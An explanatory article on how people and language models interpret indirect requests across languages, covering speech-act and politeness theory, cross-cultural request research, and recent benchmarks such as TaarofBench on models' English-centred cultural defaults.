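# How well language models understand indirect requests across languages and cultures

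## What an indirect request is and how its meaning is recovered

An indirect request has the literal form of a statement or question, but the speaker uses it to try to get the hearer to do something. For example, a guest who says "It's cold in here" next to an open window is usually asking the host to close it. A technician who says the same sentence over the phone from a refrigerated warehouse, after a colleague has asked whether the cooling works, is only reporting the temperature. The sentence has the same literal meaning in both cases, so the hearer has to use the situation to tell whether it is a request.

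Hearers can make two kinds of error. A host who replies "Yes, isn't it?" and leaves the window open has taken a request as a mere statement, which is called under-interpretation. A colleague who responds to the technician by turning the cooling down has seen a request where the speaker intended none, which is called over-interpretation. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make both errors too. People now make requests to these systems in many languages, and the forms speakers use for asking differ between languages. Philosophers and linguists developed the main concepts for describing the problem between the 1950s and the 1980s, often using English examples.

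### Speech acts and literal form

The British philosopher J. L. Austin argued in lectures at Harvard in 1955 that to say something is also to do something. He first contrasted sentences that describe with sentences that a speaker uses to perform an act, such as "I christen this ship the Joseph Stalin". According to *Speech Acts*, a handbook survey by the linguist Jerrold Sadock, Austin later dropped this contrast and concluded that every normal utterance both describes and acts. He divided what a speaker does into a locutionary act (uttering particular words with a particular sense and reference), an illocutionary act (what the speaker does in uttering them, such as stating, asking, requesting or warning) and a perlocutionary act (the effect on the hearer, intended or not). When the guest remarks on the cold, the locution is a sentence about the temperature of the room. The illocution is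 a statement and, on most accounts, also a request. The perlocution might be that the host closes the window or takes offence.

Most languages, perhaps all, have sentence types that match the most common illocutions. Sadock and Arnold Zwicky surveyed about forty languages and found that a language generally has at least one declarative type for stating, one interrogative type for asking and one imperative type for requesting or ordering. A speaker who uses an imperative to request something makes a direct request. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* gives the example "Open the window", said when the window is shut and the speaker would like some fresh air.

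In his 1975 paper *Indirect speech acts*, the American philosopher John Searle starts with the simplest case, in which a speaker means exactly and literally what he says. The hearer then recognises the speaker's intention by knowing the rules of the language. That knowledge is not enough for an indirect request, because the speaker performs one illocutionary act by performing another. The guest makes a request by stating something, and a diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" makes one by asking a question.

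Some statements and questions work better as indirect requests than others. In earlier work, Searle had listed the conditions for performing a speech act properly. For a request, two of these are that the speaker wants something done and believes the hearer can do it. David Gordon and George Lakoff noticed in 1971 that many ordinary indirect requests mention one of these conditions: the speaker either states the wish ("I'd like you to take out the garbage") or questions the ability ("Can you take out the garbage?"). "It's cold in here" does neither. It gives a reason why someone might want something done but doesn't mention the hearer, an action or a window, so the hearer has to infer the rest.

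### Working the request out

The standard explanation of how hearers recover an indirect meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice distinguished what a speaker says, in a narrow sense close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker conveys beyond it, which he called an implicature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, he was the first to note how common implicatures are in conversation and the first to analyse them.

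Grice's analysis rests on a cooperative principle, which is that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Its more specific maxims are that speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs, avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. In one of his examples, a driver standing beside a stopped car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer doesn't literally mean that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but it would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought this might be so, and the driver can take that to be implied. Grice admitted that he had framed the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that the scheme needed widening to cover talk that aims to influence what others do,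 which includes requests.

Searle applied the same kind of reasoning to indirect requests. Sadock's version of the inference, for a diner who hears "Can you pass the salt?", runs roughly as follows:

1. The speaker has asked whether I am able to do something.
2. Clearly I am able to do it.
3. So if she is being cooperative, she must mean more than a question about my abilities.
4. Being able to pass the salt is a precondition of passing it.
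5. We are at the dinner table.
6. People often like to add salt to their food.
7. She cannot add any unless she can reach it.
8. I can see that she cannot reach it.
9. So she is requesting that I pass her the salt.

Very little of this reasoning depends on knowing English. Once the hearer has understood the question, they rely on an assumption about cooperation, a fact about what requests presuppose, and four observations about meals in general and this meal. A hearer from a household where nobody salts food at the table would find the conclusion harder to reach, however good their English.

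The host can reason about the window in a similar way. The host can already feel the cold, so the guest's remark gives no new information. If the guest is cooperating, he has some other point. The cold is coming through the open window, and guests do not usually close a host's window without asking, so the host concludes that the guest would like the host to close it. This inference is less secure than the one at the dinner table, because the guest never mentions anything the host might do. In the warehouse, the technician's remark answers the colleague's question about the cooling, so the colleague has no reason to look for a further meaning.

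Grice listed what a hearer relies on in such cases: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, other background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this available and know or assume that they do. The last condition is the hardest to meet when the speaker and hearer come from different places, because the host must know how guests behave about windows and the guest must be able to count on the host knowing it.

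A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as the guest would by adding "but leave the window, I like the air". An implicature can also be indeterminate. Grice observed that when a remark has an open-ended list of possible explanations, what the speaker conveys is open-ended too. Sadock notes that "It's cold in here" might lead a hearer to close a window, light a fire or fetch a blanket. All of these would be reasonable responses, which makes it hard to test comprehension by marking one answer correct.

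### Understanding by convention

Diners probably don't go through nine steps every time somebody wants the salt. This alone does not refute Grice, who allowed that hearers often grasp an implicature intuitively and required only that they could also work it out by argument. Grammar poses a more serious difficulty.

In the early 1970s Sadock argued that "Could you...?" had become a conventional way of requesting, and that the request was the direct illocution of the sentence and not a by-product of a question. He pointed to the word "please". A diner can say "Could you please pass the salt?", but nobody can say "It's please cold in here", even to get a window closed. Similarly, "Can you please take out the garbage?" is ordinary English, while "Are you able to please take out the garbage?" sounds wrong. Both sentences ask about the same ability, and either can get the garbage taken out in the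 right circumstances. Inference from literal meaning explains why both can work as requests, but not why only one accepts "please".

Searle held that sentences like "Can you pass the salt?" are idiomatic ways of making a request, but not idioms. Morgan (1978), in *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts*, developed this view by separating conventions of language, which fix what sentences literally mean, from conventions of usage, which govern what people use those sentences for. "Can you pass the salt?" keeps its literal meaning as a question about ability, but English speakers also have a convention of using that question to ask for things. Hearers who know the convention can recognize the request directly, without working through the Gricean inference, which Morgan described as "short-circuited". This fits the way people reply. "Sure, here you are" both answers the question and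 complies with the request, whereas people don't reply to the literal meaning of an idiom like "kicked the bucket".

Morgan's compromise has held up well, though philosophers still argue about what kind of convention this is. Simons and Zollman (2019), in *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, examine English indirect requests using David Lewis's account of convention. For Lewis, roughly, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, when a different regularity would have worked just as well. If "Can you...?" is a convention in this sense, speakers of another language could have settled on a different form, and they may hear a word-for-word translation of the English formula as a real question about ability.

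Computer scientists proposed a similar combination in 1989. In *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity*, Hinkelman and Allen objected that existing programs for interpreting speech acts reasoned about a speaker's plans and ignored convention. Their method first matched linguistic features of an utterance, such as its mood, verb form and adverbs, to a range of possible speech acts. It then reasoned about the speaker's plans to rule out those that did not fit. The method could still use longer chains of reasoning, but familiar forms did not require them.

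A hearer, whether a person or a language model, therefore needs two abilities. The first is knowing fixed forms like "Can you...?", which have to be learned one by one in each language. The second is recognizing the request in a remark like "It's cold in here", which has no fixed form to learn and has to be understood from the background that speaker and hearer share. A person can have one ability without the other. A fluent foreigner, for example, may understand every fixed form but not realize that "It's cold in here" is a request to close the window.

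### Degrees of directness

In the 1980s, an international group of linguists that included Shoshana Blum-Kulka compared requests across languages in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project. They collected requests mainly with discourse-completion tasks, which are questionnaires that describe a situation and ask people to write what they would say in it. They then sorted the answers into three levels of directness.

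| Level | Example | What the hearer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Close the window." | The grammar of the sentence |
| Conventionally indirect | "Could you close the window?" | A form the language regularly uses for asking |
| Hint | "It's cold in here." | The context |

A finer version of the scale has nine categories. It separates strong hints, which mention some part of what the speaker wants ("That window is wide open"), from mild hints, which mention none of it. The project's coders counted statements of wanting, such as "I'd like you to close the window", as direct because they leave little doubt about what the speaker wants. Gordon and Lakoff treat the same sentence as a standard example of an indirect request. Measurements of how indirectly speakers of a language make requests therefore depend partly on the coding scheme.

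### Face and the weight of a request

The most influential explanation of why the guest hinted instead of saying "Close the window" comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Their theory of politeness builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, a person's public self-image. They divided face into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to act freely and without imposition. Any request threatens the hearer's negative face because it puts pressure on the hearer to act. Asking "Can you pass the salt?" eases the pressure because, as Sadock explains, it gives the hearer a technical way to decline without losing face. A hint eases it further, because the host can ignore a remark about the temperature without refusing a request, and he looks considerate if he closes the window.

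Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers choose how much care to take according to the weight of the request:

W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition their culture considers the request to be. Each takes a value on a short scale. As W rises, speakers move from plain imperatives to friendly or deferential requests, then to hints, and finally to not asking.

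Suppose each factor is scored from 1 to 5. For a guest asking an old friend to close the window, the weight is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and "Close the window, will you?" is enough. For a new employee in a first meeting with the company's director, distance might be 4 and power 5. The request itself still scores 1, but the total is now 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, and "It's a little cold in here" seems safer. The formula also gives very different situations the same weight. Asking to borrow the old friend's car for a week (1 + 1 + 5) scores 7, and so does asking a stranger of equal standing on a train to close the window (5 + 1 + 1), though people may not take the same care in both. Other scholars have questioned the theory itself and disputed Brown and Levinson's claim that it holds for every culture.

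The formula describes how speakers phrase requests, but hearers can also use it to infer what a speaker means. A director who knows that new staff would never tell her to close a window has good reason to consider that a remark from one of them about the cold may be a request.

Blum-Kulka argued in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987) that politeness also requires clarity, so a less direct request is not always more polite. A hint avoids an open demand but makes the hearer work out what the speaker wants, which is also an imposition. On this view, a conventionally indirect request can be more considerate than a hint because it softens the demand while keeping it clear.

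### How a language model comes to interpret a request

Developers first train a language model to predict text, without programming these conventions into it. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's numerical settings to raise the probability of the fragment that actually follows, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In novels and film scripts, people who hear "Can you pass the salt?" tend to pass it, so a model that predicts such passages well has learned something close to Morgan's convention of usage, without anyone having written out the nine steps for it. Text provides less consistent evidence about hints, because each one depends on its setting. "It's cold in here" is a partial exception, because linguists have used it as a stock example for decades and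 a model's training text very likely includes it many times with the explanation attached.

Prediction alone does not make a model respond to a request. Given "Can you summarise this article?", a model with no further training might continue with a second question, because in its training text such sentences often stand in lists of exam questions. Developers deal with this through alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as they intend. In a common version, people first write examples of good answers, and the model trains on those. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same message and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, known as a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The scores are set so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

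P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, the developer trains the original model to produce answers that score highly. Many developers now replace some of the human comparisons with judgements from another AI model that works from written principles.

Suppose a user types "It's cold in here" to an assistant that controls the heating. The assistant could turn the heating up, ask whether the user would like that, or agree that it is cold. It has much less context than the host in the living room had, because it cannot see a window and usually doesn't know how the user talks to friends or to directors. The response it learns to give depends heavily on which one the raters preferred, and they will have relied on their own sense of what people mean by such a remark. If most of them favoured turning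 the heating up, training pushes the model towards treating similar remarks as requests, even when the user is only making conversation.

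## How far requesting differs between languages

Speakers of different languages have much the same ways of asking for things. They can use an imperative, a conventional formula or a hint. They differ in how often they use each one and in how polite it sounds to them. Most of the comparative evidence comes from questionnaires, which show clear differences between languages. More recent studies of people filmed at home find much more similarity. The two kinds of study cover different kinds of request, and neither supports the popular belief that English speakers ask directly while speakers of other languages hint.

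### Evidence from questionnaires

Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain described the design of the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project in their 1984 article *Requests and apologies*. The researchers gave university students short written dialogues with one line missing. In one of them, a student called Larry has left a shared kitchen in a mess after a party, and his flatmate John needs to start cooking for guests coming that evening. The respondent fills in what John says to Larry, who replies in the next line that he will get to it right away. Eight of the dialogues called for a request and eight for an apology. The dialogues varied in how well the two people knew each other and which of them had more power. Teams in several countries used versions of the same set, so that German and Hebrew speakers, for example, would respond to the same situations.

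The coders then separated the core of each request from the words around it. In "Larry, could you clean up the kitchen? I've got people coming", the name gets Larry's attention and the second sentence gives a reason. The coders judged how direct the request was from the question alone. If John had said only "I've got people coming", they would have classed it as a hint.

*Cross-cultural pragmatics* (Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper, 1989) brought together the project's main studies. One compared requests in Hebrew, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish, Australian English and German. Conventionally indirect requests were the most common type in all five. They made up over half of the requests in Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish and a much larger share in Australian English, according to *Request strategies across languages* (2013), an online summary of this research. The Argentinians wrote direct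 requests most often, followed by the Israelis. The French-speaking Canadians and the Germans were in the middle, and the Australians wrote them least often. Hints were rare in every language.

English was therefore the least direct of the five languages. The English speakers in the comparison were all Australian students, but other varieties of English show a similar preference. *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (Ogiermann, 2009) describes conventionally indirect requests as the most frequent type in English and German, whereas scholars have given direct requests a central role in Polish and Russian. English speakers are indirect mainly in using questions such as "Could you...?", which hardly anyone misunderstands. The figures are not evidence that they hint more than other people or understand hints better.

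### Whether indirect requests are more polite

In 1987, Blum-Kulka asked speakers of Hebrew and of English to rate different ways of making a request in a described situation. Both groups found conventionally indirect requests the most polite and considered direct requests impolite. They rated hints as less polite than conventionally indirect requests, even though they judged hints the most indirect, with average ratings of 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. Conventionally indirect requests were much closer to the direct end of the scale, at 3.0 and 2.7. Blum-Kulka based her argument that politeness requires clarity on these ratings.

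The ratings for "Can you...?" were low partly because the situation had already made it clear that somebody wanted something. In another experiment, Blum-Kulka presented such sentences with no context and asked whether each was a request, a question or possibly either. Half the participants said that "Can you open the window?" could be either. When she added "please", everyone agreed that it was a request. The results were the same in English and Hebrew. Even native speakers, then, do not always recognize a conventional request without context, which matters for any test that presents sentences that way.

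Israelis rated hints as less polite than Americans did. Blum-Kulka linked this to the Israeli ideal of *dugri* or "straight" talk, which the ethnographer Tamar Katriel had studied. People who value *dugri* speech associate it with sincerity and solidarity, and think it justifies setting aside concerns about face. Americans also value plain talk, but on this account that doesn't include making the purpose of a remark obvious.

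Blum-Kulka saw two ways to interpret the findings. All cultures might care about clarity but weigh it differently against face. A stronger interpretation is that clarity might be an essential part of politeness everywhere. Evidence from two languages could not settle the matter, and she called for more comparisons.

Korean complicates both interpretations. When researchers applied the same nine categories to Korean, they found no significant correlation between politeness and hints, or between politeness and suggestions such as "How about cleaning up?". Korean speakers also considered some direct requests polite, including those that state what the speaker wants or explicitly say that the speaker is asking. Clarity doesn't make a request less polite in Korean, and the question form that makes a request polite in English matters less. Leyla Marti's 2006 study of Turkish, which used a questionnaire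 and a separate politeness rating task, similarly found that indirectness and politeness were related, but not linearly.

In Polish, a request can be both direct and polite. At one family meal recorded in Poland, a woman who wants the horseradish says *poproszę chrzan*, literally "I ask for horseradish", and another woman passes it. The project's coders would count this request as direct because *poproszę* names the act of asking. A learner taught that directness is rude might avoid this ordinary polite phrase.

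### The dispute over universals

In a 1985 paper comparing Polish and English, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka challenged Brown and Levinson's claim that their theory holds for every culture. She argued that scholars had mistaken the habits of English speakers for general principles of politeness. The paper opens with a Polish host in Australia welcoming a distinguished guest with the words "Mrs. Vanessa! Please! Sit! Sit!" In Polish this is warm hospitality, but to an English speaker it may sound like an order to a dog. Wierzbicka observed that English severely restricts the bare imperative and uses questions for requests instead. Many of these questions would sound like real questions or even criticism if translated word for word into Polish.

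Later research supports Wierzbicka's point about English more than her account of Polish. Ogiermann gave speakers of English, German, Polish and Russian a request scenario that earlier studies had often used. Speakers of all four languages mostly chose a conventionally indirect request, including the Polish and Russian speakers, who had been thought to make little use of such questions. Speakers of different languages still preferred different words and grammatical forms for softening the request. In *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English*, Chalupnik cites this work to argue that Wierzbicka's widely quoted account seems wrong to suggest that Poles prefer imperatives for requests.

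Softening can depend on details that a three-level scale ignores. In *Conventionalized Politeness in Russian Requests*, 15 people from Moscow ranked 14 Russian sentences ranging from typical questions to typical imperatives. Their judgements shifted with intonation, word order and verbal aspect (the grammatical marking of whether an action is seen as complete). Many also said their answer would depend on the situation. Two Czech speakers and two Polish speakers read equivalent sentences in their own languages and interpreted some of the same markings differently. The sample is very small, but it suggests that even closely related languages with matching grammar may follow different conventions.

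Japanese scholars raised a more basic objection. In Brown and Levinson's theory, a speaker decides how much care a request needs and picks a strategy to match. Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that much Japanese politeness isn't strategic in this sense. A Japanese speaker has to choose between plain and honorific verb forms even for a statement that threatens nobody's face, such as "The professor read this". The choice shows that the speaker recognizes the relationship and knows what it calls for. Ide called this *wakimae*, or discernment. In an earlier study, she and her colleagues asked students in Japan and the United States which expressions they would use to borrow a pen from various people. The Japanese students agreed much more closely than the Americans on which expression suited each person.

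If Ide is right, a request's level of directness is only part of the information a Japanese hearer uses. A request with honorific verb forms and one with plain ones can have the same sentence type and fall into the same category on the project's scale, yet only the honorific one may be acceptable from a student to a professor. English has no comparable system of verb forms, so a translator into English has to leave the distinction out or express it another way, perhaps by adding "I was wondering if".

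The disagreement is narrower than it can appear. Leech and Larina, in *Politeness*, note that the "Eastern" critique, which accuses Brown and Levinson of bias towards Western values, has moved closer to cultural relativism. They point out that Brown and Levinson expected the application of their principles to vary across cultures and subcultures. Leech and Larina take a similar position, though they would not insist on calling the principles universal. Both sides can accept that people everywhere take account of others' feelings when they ask for something. The evidence from Korean and Japanese counts against the narrower claim that people everywhere do this by making the request less direct.

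### Requests in recorded conversation

Questionnaires record what people think they would say. Floyd, Rossi and Enfield (2020), in *Getting others to do things*, object that these beliefs may not match what people do, and that filling in a form is very unlike having a conversation. Their team filmed informal conversations in eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Cha'palaa in Ecuador, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. They looked for moments when one person's words or behaviour led another to do something practical on the spot, such as pass a knife or move out of the way. They called these moments recruitments, which include requests and also help that nobody asked for.

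Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, analysed 1,100 of these events from about 41 hours of recordings, an average of one every 2.3 minutes. The rate ranged from one every 74 seconds in Siwu to one every 4 minutes and 24 seconds in Cha'palaa, but what people were doing explained the variation better than their language did. People who were cooking or repairing something together needed help more often than people who were just talking. In all eight languages people usually complied, on average seven times as often as they refused, and when they refused they normally gave a reason. It made no difference whether the people were related.

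The team did find some differences. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests significantly more often than average. Joe Blythe, who studied the recordings, suggests this may be a way to cope with persistent demands for goods and services without openly refusing them. English and Italian speakers were more likely to say something like "sure" when they complied, while speakers of most of the other languages tended to just do what was needed. A researcher quoted by Radboud University, where several members of the team worked, concluded that people should be more careful with claims that emphasize cultural differences.

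The wording of requests varies more between languages than how often people ask or how others respond. The chapters on English, Polish and Lao in Floyd and colleagues' volume count how often speakers used each sentence type. The table gives each type as a share of the requests that contained a clause, which excludes one-word requests such as "fork".

| Sentence type | English | Polish | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|
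| Imperative | 40% | 58% | 83% |
| Question | 42% | 9% | 11% |
| Statement | 18% | 29% | 6% |
| Infinitive | – | 4% | – |

English speakers again stand out for phrasing requests as questions. But these speakers, most of them North American, used imperatives almost as often, which few people would guess from the Australian questionnaires. The speakers were mostly friends and relatives making small requests during a shared activity. When a girl at a family lunch turns down some pickles and her relative says "ask dad", the imperative is not rude, because the family is already offering the pickles round. On Brown and Levinson's formula, distance, power and imposition are all low in such cases, so speakers have little reason to be indirect.

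The same explanation reconciles the two sets of findings on Polish. Ogiermann's respondents usually wrote conventionally indirect requests. Jörg Zinken, who wrote the Polish chapter for Floyd and colleagues, found only four "can you" or "will you" requests among about 200. In three of the four, the hearer either ignored the request or complied with obvious annoyance. Zinken suggests that Polish speakers may keep this form for requests they consider especially sensitive. If so, it would suit a questionnaire about asking a favour but sound strange at the dinner table, where "Can you pass me the butter?" is unremarkable in English. A Pole and an American could then agree on how to ask a big favour but misjudge each other's small everyday requests.

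English also has finer distinctions. Kobin Kendrick, who wrote the English chapter, found that speakers in his recordings tended to use "can you" when nothing stood in the way of the request, as when a daughter asked for butter that was right beside her mother's plate. They tended to use "will you" when the hearer was busy, as when a woman wanted a beer from a friend who was talking to someone else. Speakers also used "can you", but never "will you", to complain that someone should already have done something. One man asked a woman to get the milk off her chin because they were being filmed. Kendrick warns that he would need more data to be sure of the difference. Few English speakers could explain this pattern, and a learner who knows only that both forms are polite would miss the complaint.

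Lao speakers phrase few requests as questions, but they can adjust the tone of an imperative by ending it with a short particle. N. J. Enfield's chapter describes particles that show, for example, how urgent the request is, how far the speaker expects the hearer to comply, or how small the speaker wants the imposition to seem. In one recording, someone using a hose in an outdoor kitchen calls to two men indoors to turn off the water, and ends the sentence with a softening particle. Of the 124 Lao imperatives with the most common kinds of marking, 78 had a particle. All of these count as plain imperatives on the directness scale, and they may look plain in English too unless the translator adds something like "please".

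People in the recordings also hint, and their hints sometimes fail. In one Polish family, Marta needs a stool and asks her husband, who is sitting across the table, whether he has a free one there. He answers "I do" and does nothing, so Marta fetches it herself. He has taken her question too literally, although they share a language and a culture. Enfield describes a Lao visitor who watches her neighbour put meat on skewers to sell and asks, "Why don't you ever grill any of these?" Enfield interprets this as a hint that the visitor would like some. The neighbour goes on threading meat, and the recording doesn't show whether she missed the hint or chose to ignore it.

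The recordings cannot show how often such failures happen. Floyd and colleagues counted an unsuccessful attempt only if the speaker had asked explicitly or tried again, so they left out hints that got no response and that the speaker then dropped. This rule was sensible, since an observer cannot know whether a remark about the cold was meant as a request if nobody acts on it. But it excludes the cases in which a hearer took a hint for a mere statement, so the high rate of compliance is weak evidence of how well people understand hints.

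Questionnaires have a related weakness, which may partly explain why the project found few hints. In the kitchen dialogue, Larry's printed reply tells the respondent that John's line will work, so there is no reason to write something vague that Larry might misunderstand or pretend not to understand. Respondents also can't point, look meaningfully at the dirty dishes, or clean up themselves and say nothing. The project's comparison between languages also assumes that the same situation has the same meaning everywhere. If asking a flatmate to clean is a bigger imposition in one country than in another, a difference in the answers may reflect views about flatmates rather than the language.

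Leslie Beebe and Martha Cummings compared how English teachers refused a request to help at a conference, which one group received in writing and another by telephone. The written refusals used much the same stock formulas as the spoken ones, but were shorter, less repetitive and less emotional. This suggests that questionnaires are a reasonable guide to which formulas a language has for asking, but much weaker evidence of how often people hint or how a request develops over several turns. Recordings avoid this problem, but they rarely capture an employee asking a director for a favour, and researchers cannot repeat the same situation in eight languages.

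### High-context and low-context cultures

Many people explain differences in directness with a distinction from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall. In *Beyond Culture* (1976), Hall described communication as high-context when most of the information is in the setting or in what people already know, and as low-context when most of it is in the words. He put Japan towards the high-context end, and Germany, Switzerland and, to a lesser degree, the United States towards the low-context end. Writers on intercultural business turned this into a ranking of countries, with Arab and Latin American cultures generally among the high-context ones. Readers can easily conclude from the ranking that people hint in high-context cultures and say what they want in low-context ones.

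The evidence on requests does not fit Hall's model. By that model, Argentinians should have been more indirect than Australians and Germans, but they were the most direct of the five groups. Lao villagers who have known each other all their lives share about as much context as people can, yet they mostly used imperatives. In 2008, Peter Cardon reviewed 224 articles from business and technical communication journals and found that Hall's model was their most cited theory of intercultural communication, but that few of them had tested it. When researchers did test it, the results often went against it, particularly on directness. Markus Kittler and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the usual classification of countries rested on inadequate evidence.

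One problem with the ranking is that it treats directness and dependence on context as the same thing. A request can be direct and still depend heavily on context. In one of Enfield's recordings, a Lao father holds out a knife to his son and says, roughly, "Take this, cut". Grammatically this is as direct as a request can be, but only someone who is there and knows about the rattan shoots can tell what needs cutting. "I would be very grateful if you could cut these rattan shoots with this knife" is less direct, yet a stranger could understand it from the words alone. Hall was writing about how much people leave unsaid, and his idea may be useful for that, but it doesn't predict how often they will use an imperative or a hint.

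The distinction fits some comparisons between East Asia and North America better. In 1997, the psychologist Thomas Holtgraves developed a questionnaire that separately measures how often people speak indirectly and how often they look for indirect meanings in what others say. Koreans scored higher than Americans on both. However, the scores are self-reported, and a Korean and an American who both say they often look for hidden meanings may have different standards for "often". The questionnaire also covers indirectness in general, including criticism and refusals, not just requests. The Koreans in Holtgraves's study may well hint more than Americans, but one such contrast does not justify dividing the world's cultures into two groups.

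### Misreading people from other cultures

If the Koreans and Americans in Holtgraves's study behave as they say they do, they are likely to misread each other in opposite ways. An American would take some of a Korean colleague's hints for plain remarks, and the Korean would find requests or criticism in things the American meant literally. This is a prediction, because Holtgraves measured general habits and not mistakes in conversation. Other studies have tested how people interpret particular remarks.

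The linguist Deborah Tannen published one such study in 1981. Her participants read a short exchange in which a wife tells her husband that a friend is having a party and asks if he wants to go. He says "OK". Participants then chose whether he agreed because he felt like going, or because he took her question as a hint that she wanted to go and agreed to please her. The second explanation was chosen by 48% of Greeks, 32% of Americans of non-Greek background, and 43% of Greek Americans, many of whom spoke no Greek. The groups had only about 25 to 30 members each, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the Greek Americans' answers suggest that people can inherit habits of interpretation from their families without the language. If so, knowing what language someone speaks is not enough to predict how they will understand a hint.

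Lawrence Bouton carried out the best-known tests of how well outsiders understand implied meanings in English. In the 1980s he gave 436 international students at an American university a multiple-choice test on short English dialogues and compared their answers with those of 28 Americans. In one dialogue, a teacher is asked what he thought of a student's paper and says it was well typed. The Americans understood this as criticism, but many of the international students did not, and some thought he liked the paper. Overall, the students chose the same interpretation as the Americans about three quarters of the time, even though their English was good enough for university study. Their scores also varied by home country.

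Few of Bouton's items were requests, so his figures cannot serve as an error rate for hints like "It's cold in here", although indirect criticism and indirect requests require the same kind of inference. His test also counted as correct the answer Americans usually gave, so a student who chose another answer may have reasoned well from different assumptions about how teachers behave.

Bouton later retested some of the students to see what living in the United States had taught them. After four and a half years, one group interpreted nearly all the dialogues as Americans did, and most of their remaining errors came from unfamiliar details of American life. After 17 months, a second group had improved but still had trouble with indirect criticism, irony and what Bouton called the Pope question, in which a speaker answers "Is the Pope Catholic?" to mean "obviously yes". In a further experiment,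 Bouton taught some of these patterns in class. After a few hours of lessons, the students improved greatly on implicatures that follow a formula, such as the Pope question, but little on those that depend on the particular situation, which they had mostly found easy from the start.

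## The case that models read requests by English-speaking conventions

Language models could misread requests for the same reason Bouton's students misread American remarks, which they judged by the habits they had brought with them. Most models learn from more text in English than in any other language, and may pick up English speakers' habits along with the language. On this view, a model interprets a Persian or Tamil speaker's request as if an English speaker had made it.

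A model that reads requests by English-speaking conventions would carry over English habits, such as asking for favours with a "can you" question, thanking people for compliments and accepting an offer that sounds sincere. English speakers are not especially direct when they ask for things, although people often describe this as a bias towards Western directness.

The weaker version of this view is that a model assumes an English-speaking setting only when nothing in the prompt points elsewhere. The stronger version is that the model follows English-speaking conventions even when the prompt is in Tamil or says that the speaker is in Iran, which would be a more serious problem.

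### The default when no culture is named

There is good evidence for the weaker version, though it comes from questions about manners in general. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 9,261 situations from 75 countries and asked what a person should do in each. In one, a birthday guest hands the host a wrapped present, which a host in Indonesia would normally put aside to open later. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched local norms more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for other countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the model. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points.

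The researchers also measured how much naming a country changed each model's internal activity just before it answered. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models, so the models were already treating cases with no named country much like American ones.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found a similar default in GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model how acceptable people would find 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, first for 90 named societies and then with no society named. For three of the models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. But when the same ratings were compared with real survey answers from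 each society, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness. The default therefore reflects a model's picture of American norms, which may differ from the norms Americans report.

The default also varies by subject. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compares how models treat several concepts with and without a named culture. It reports that with no culture named, the treatment of time was closer to the American version than to the Indian or Brazilian one, but no closer to the American version than to the Japanese or Chinese one. For success and freedom, the default was sometimes closer to another country's version than to the American one.

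None of this research tested requests. Someone can know that Indonesians put presents aside and still miss an Indonesian's hint.

### Taarof

A taxi driver in Iran may tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian would recognize the offer as *taarof* and insist on paying. *Taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers, decline them and insist, often without meaning the words literally. A visitor who thanks the driver and leaves without paying has made a mistake much like under-interpretation.

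In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) turned such situations into TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-plays. They collected about 30 kinds of taarof from academic and cultural sources, wrote the original scenarios by hand and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. Five native Persian speakers with relevant expertise reviewed the results. Each prompt describes a scene in Iran, gives the model a role and ends with a line for it to answer. Persian manners call for taarof in about 70% of the scenarios. It would be out of place in the rest, such as one where an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, because declining could seem disrespectful.

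GPT-4 judged whether each reply met a written description of the expected behaviour. Its judgements matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, in three groups of 11. The people in one group were heritage speakers, who know Persian through their families.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
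| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. All date from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. The table gives results for prompts in English.

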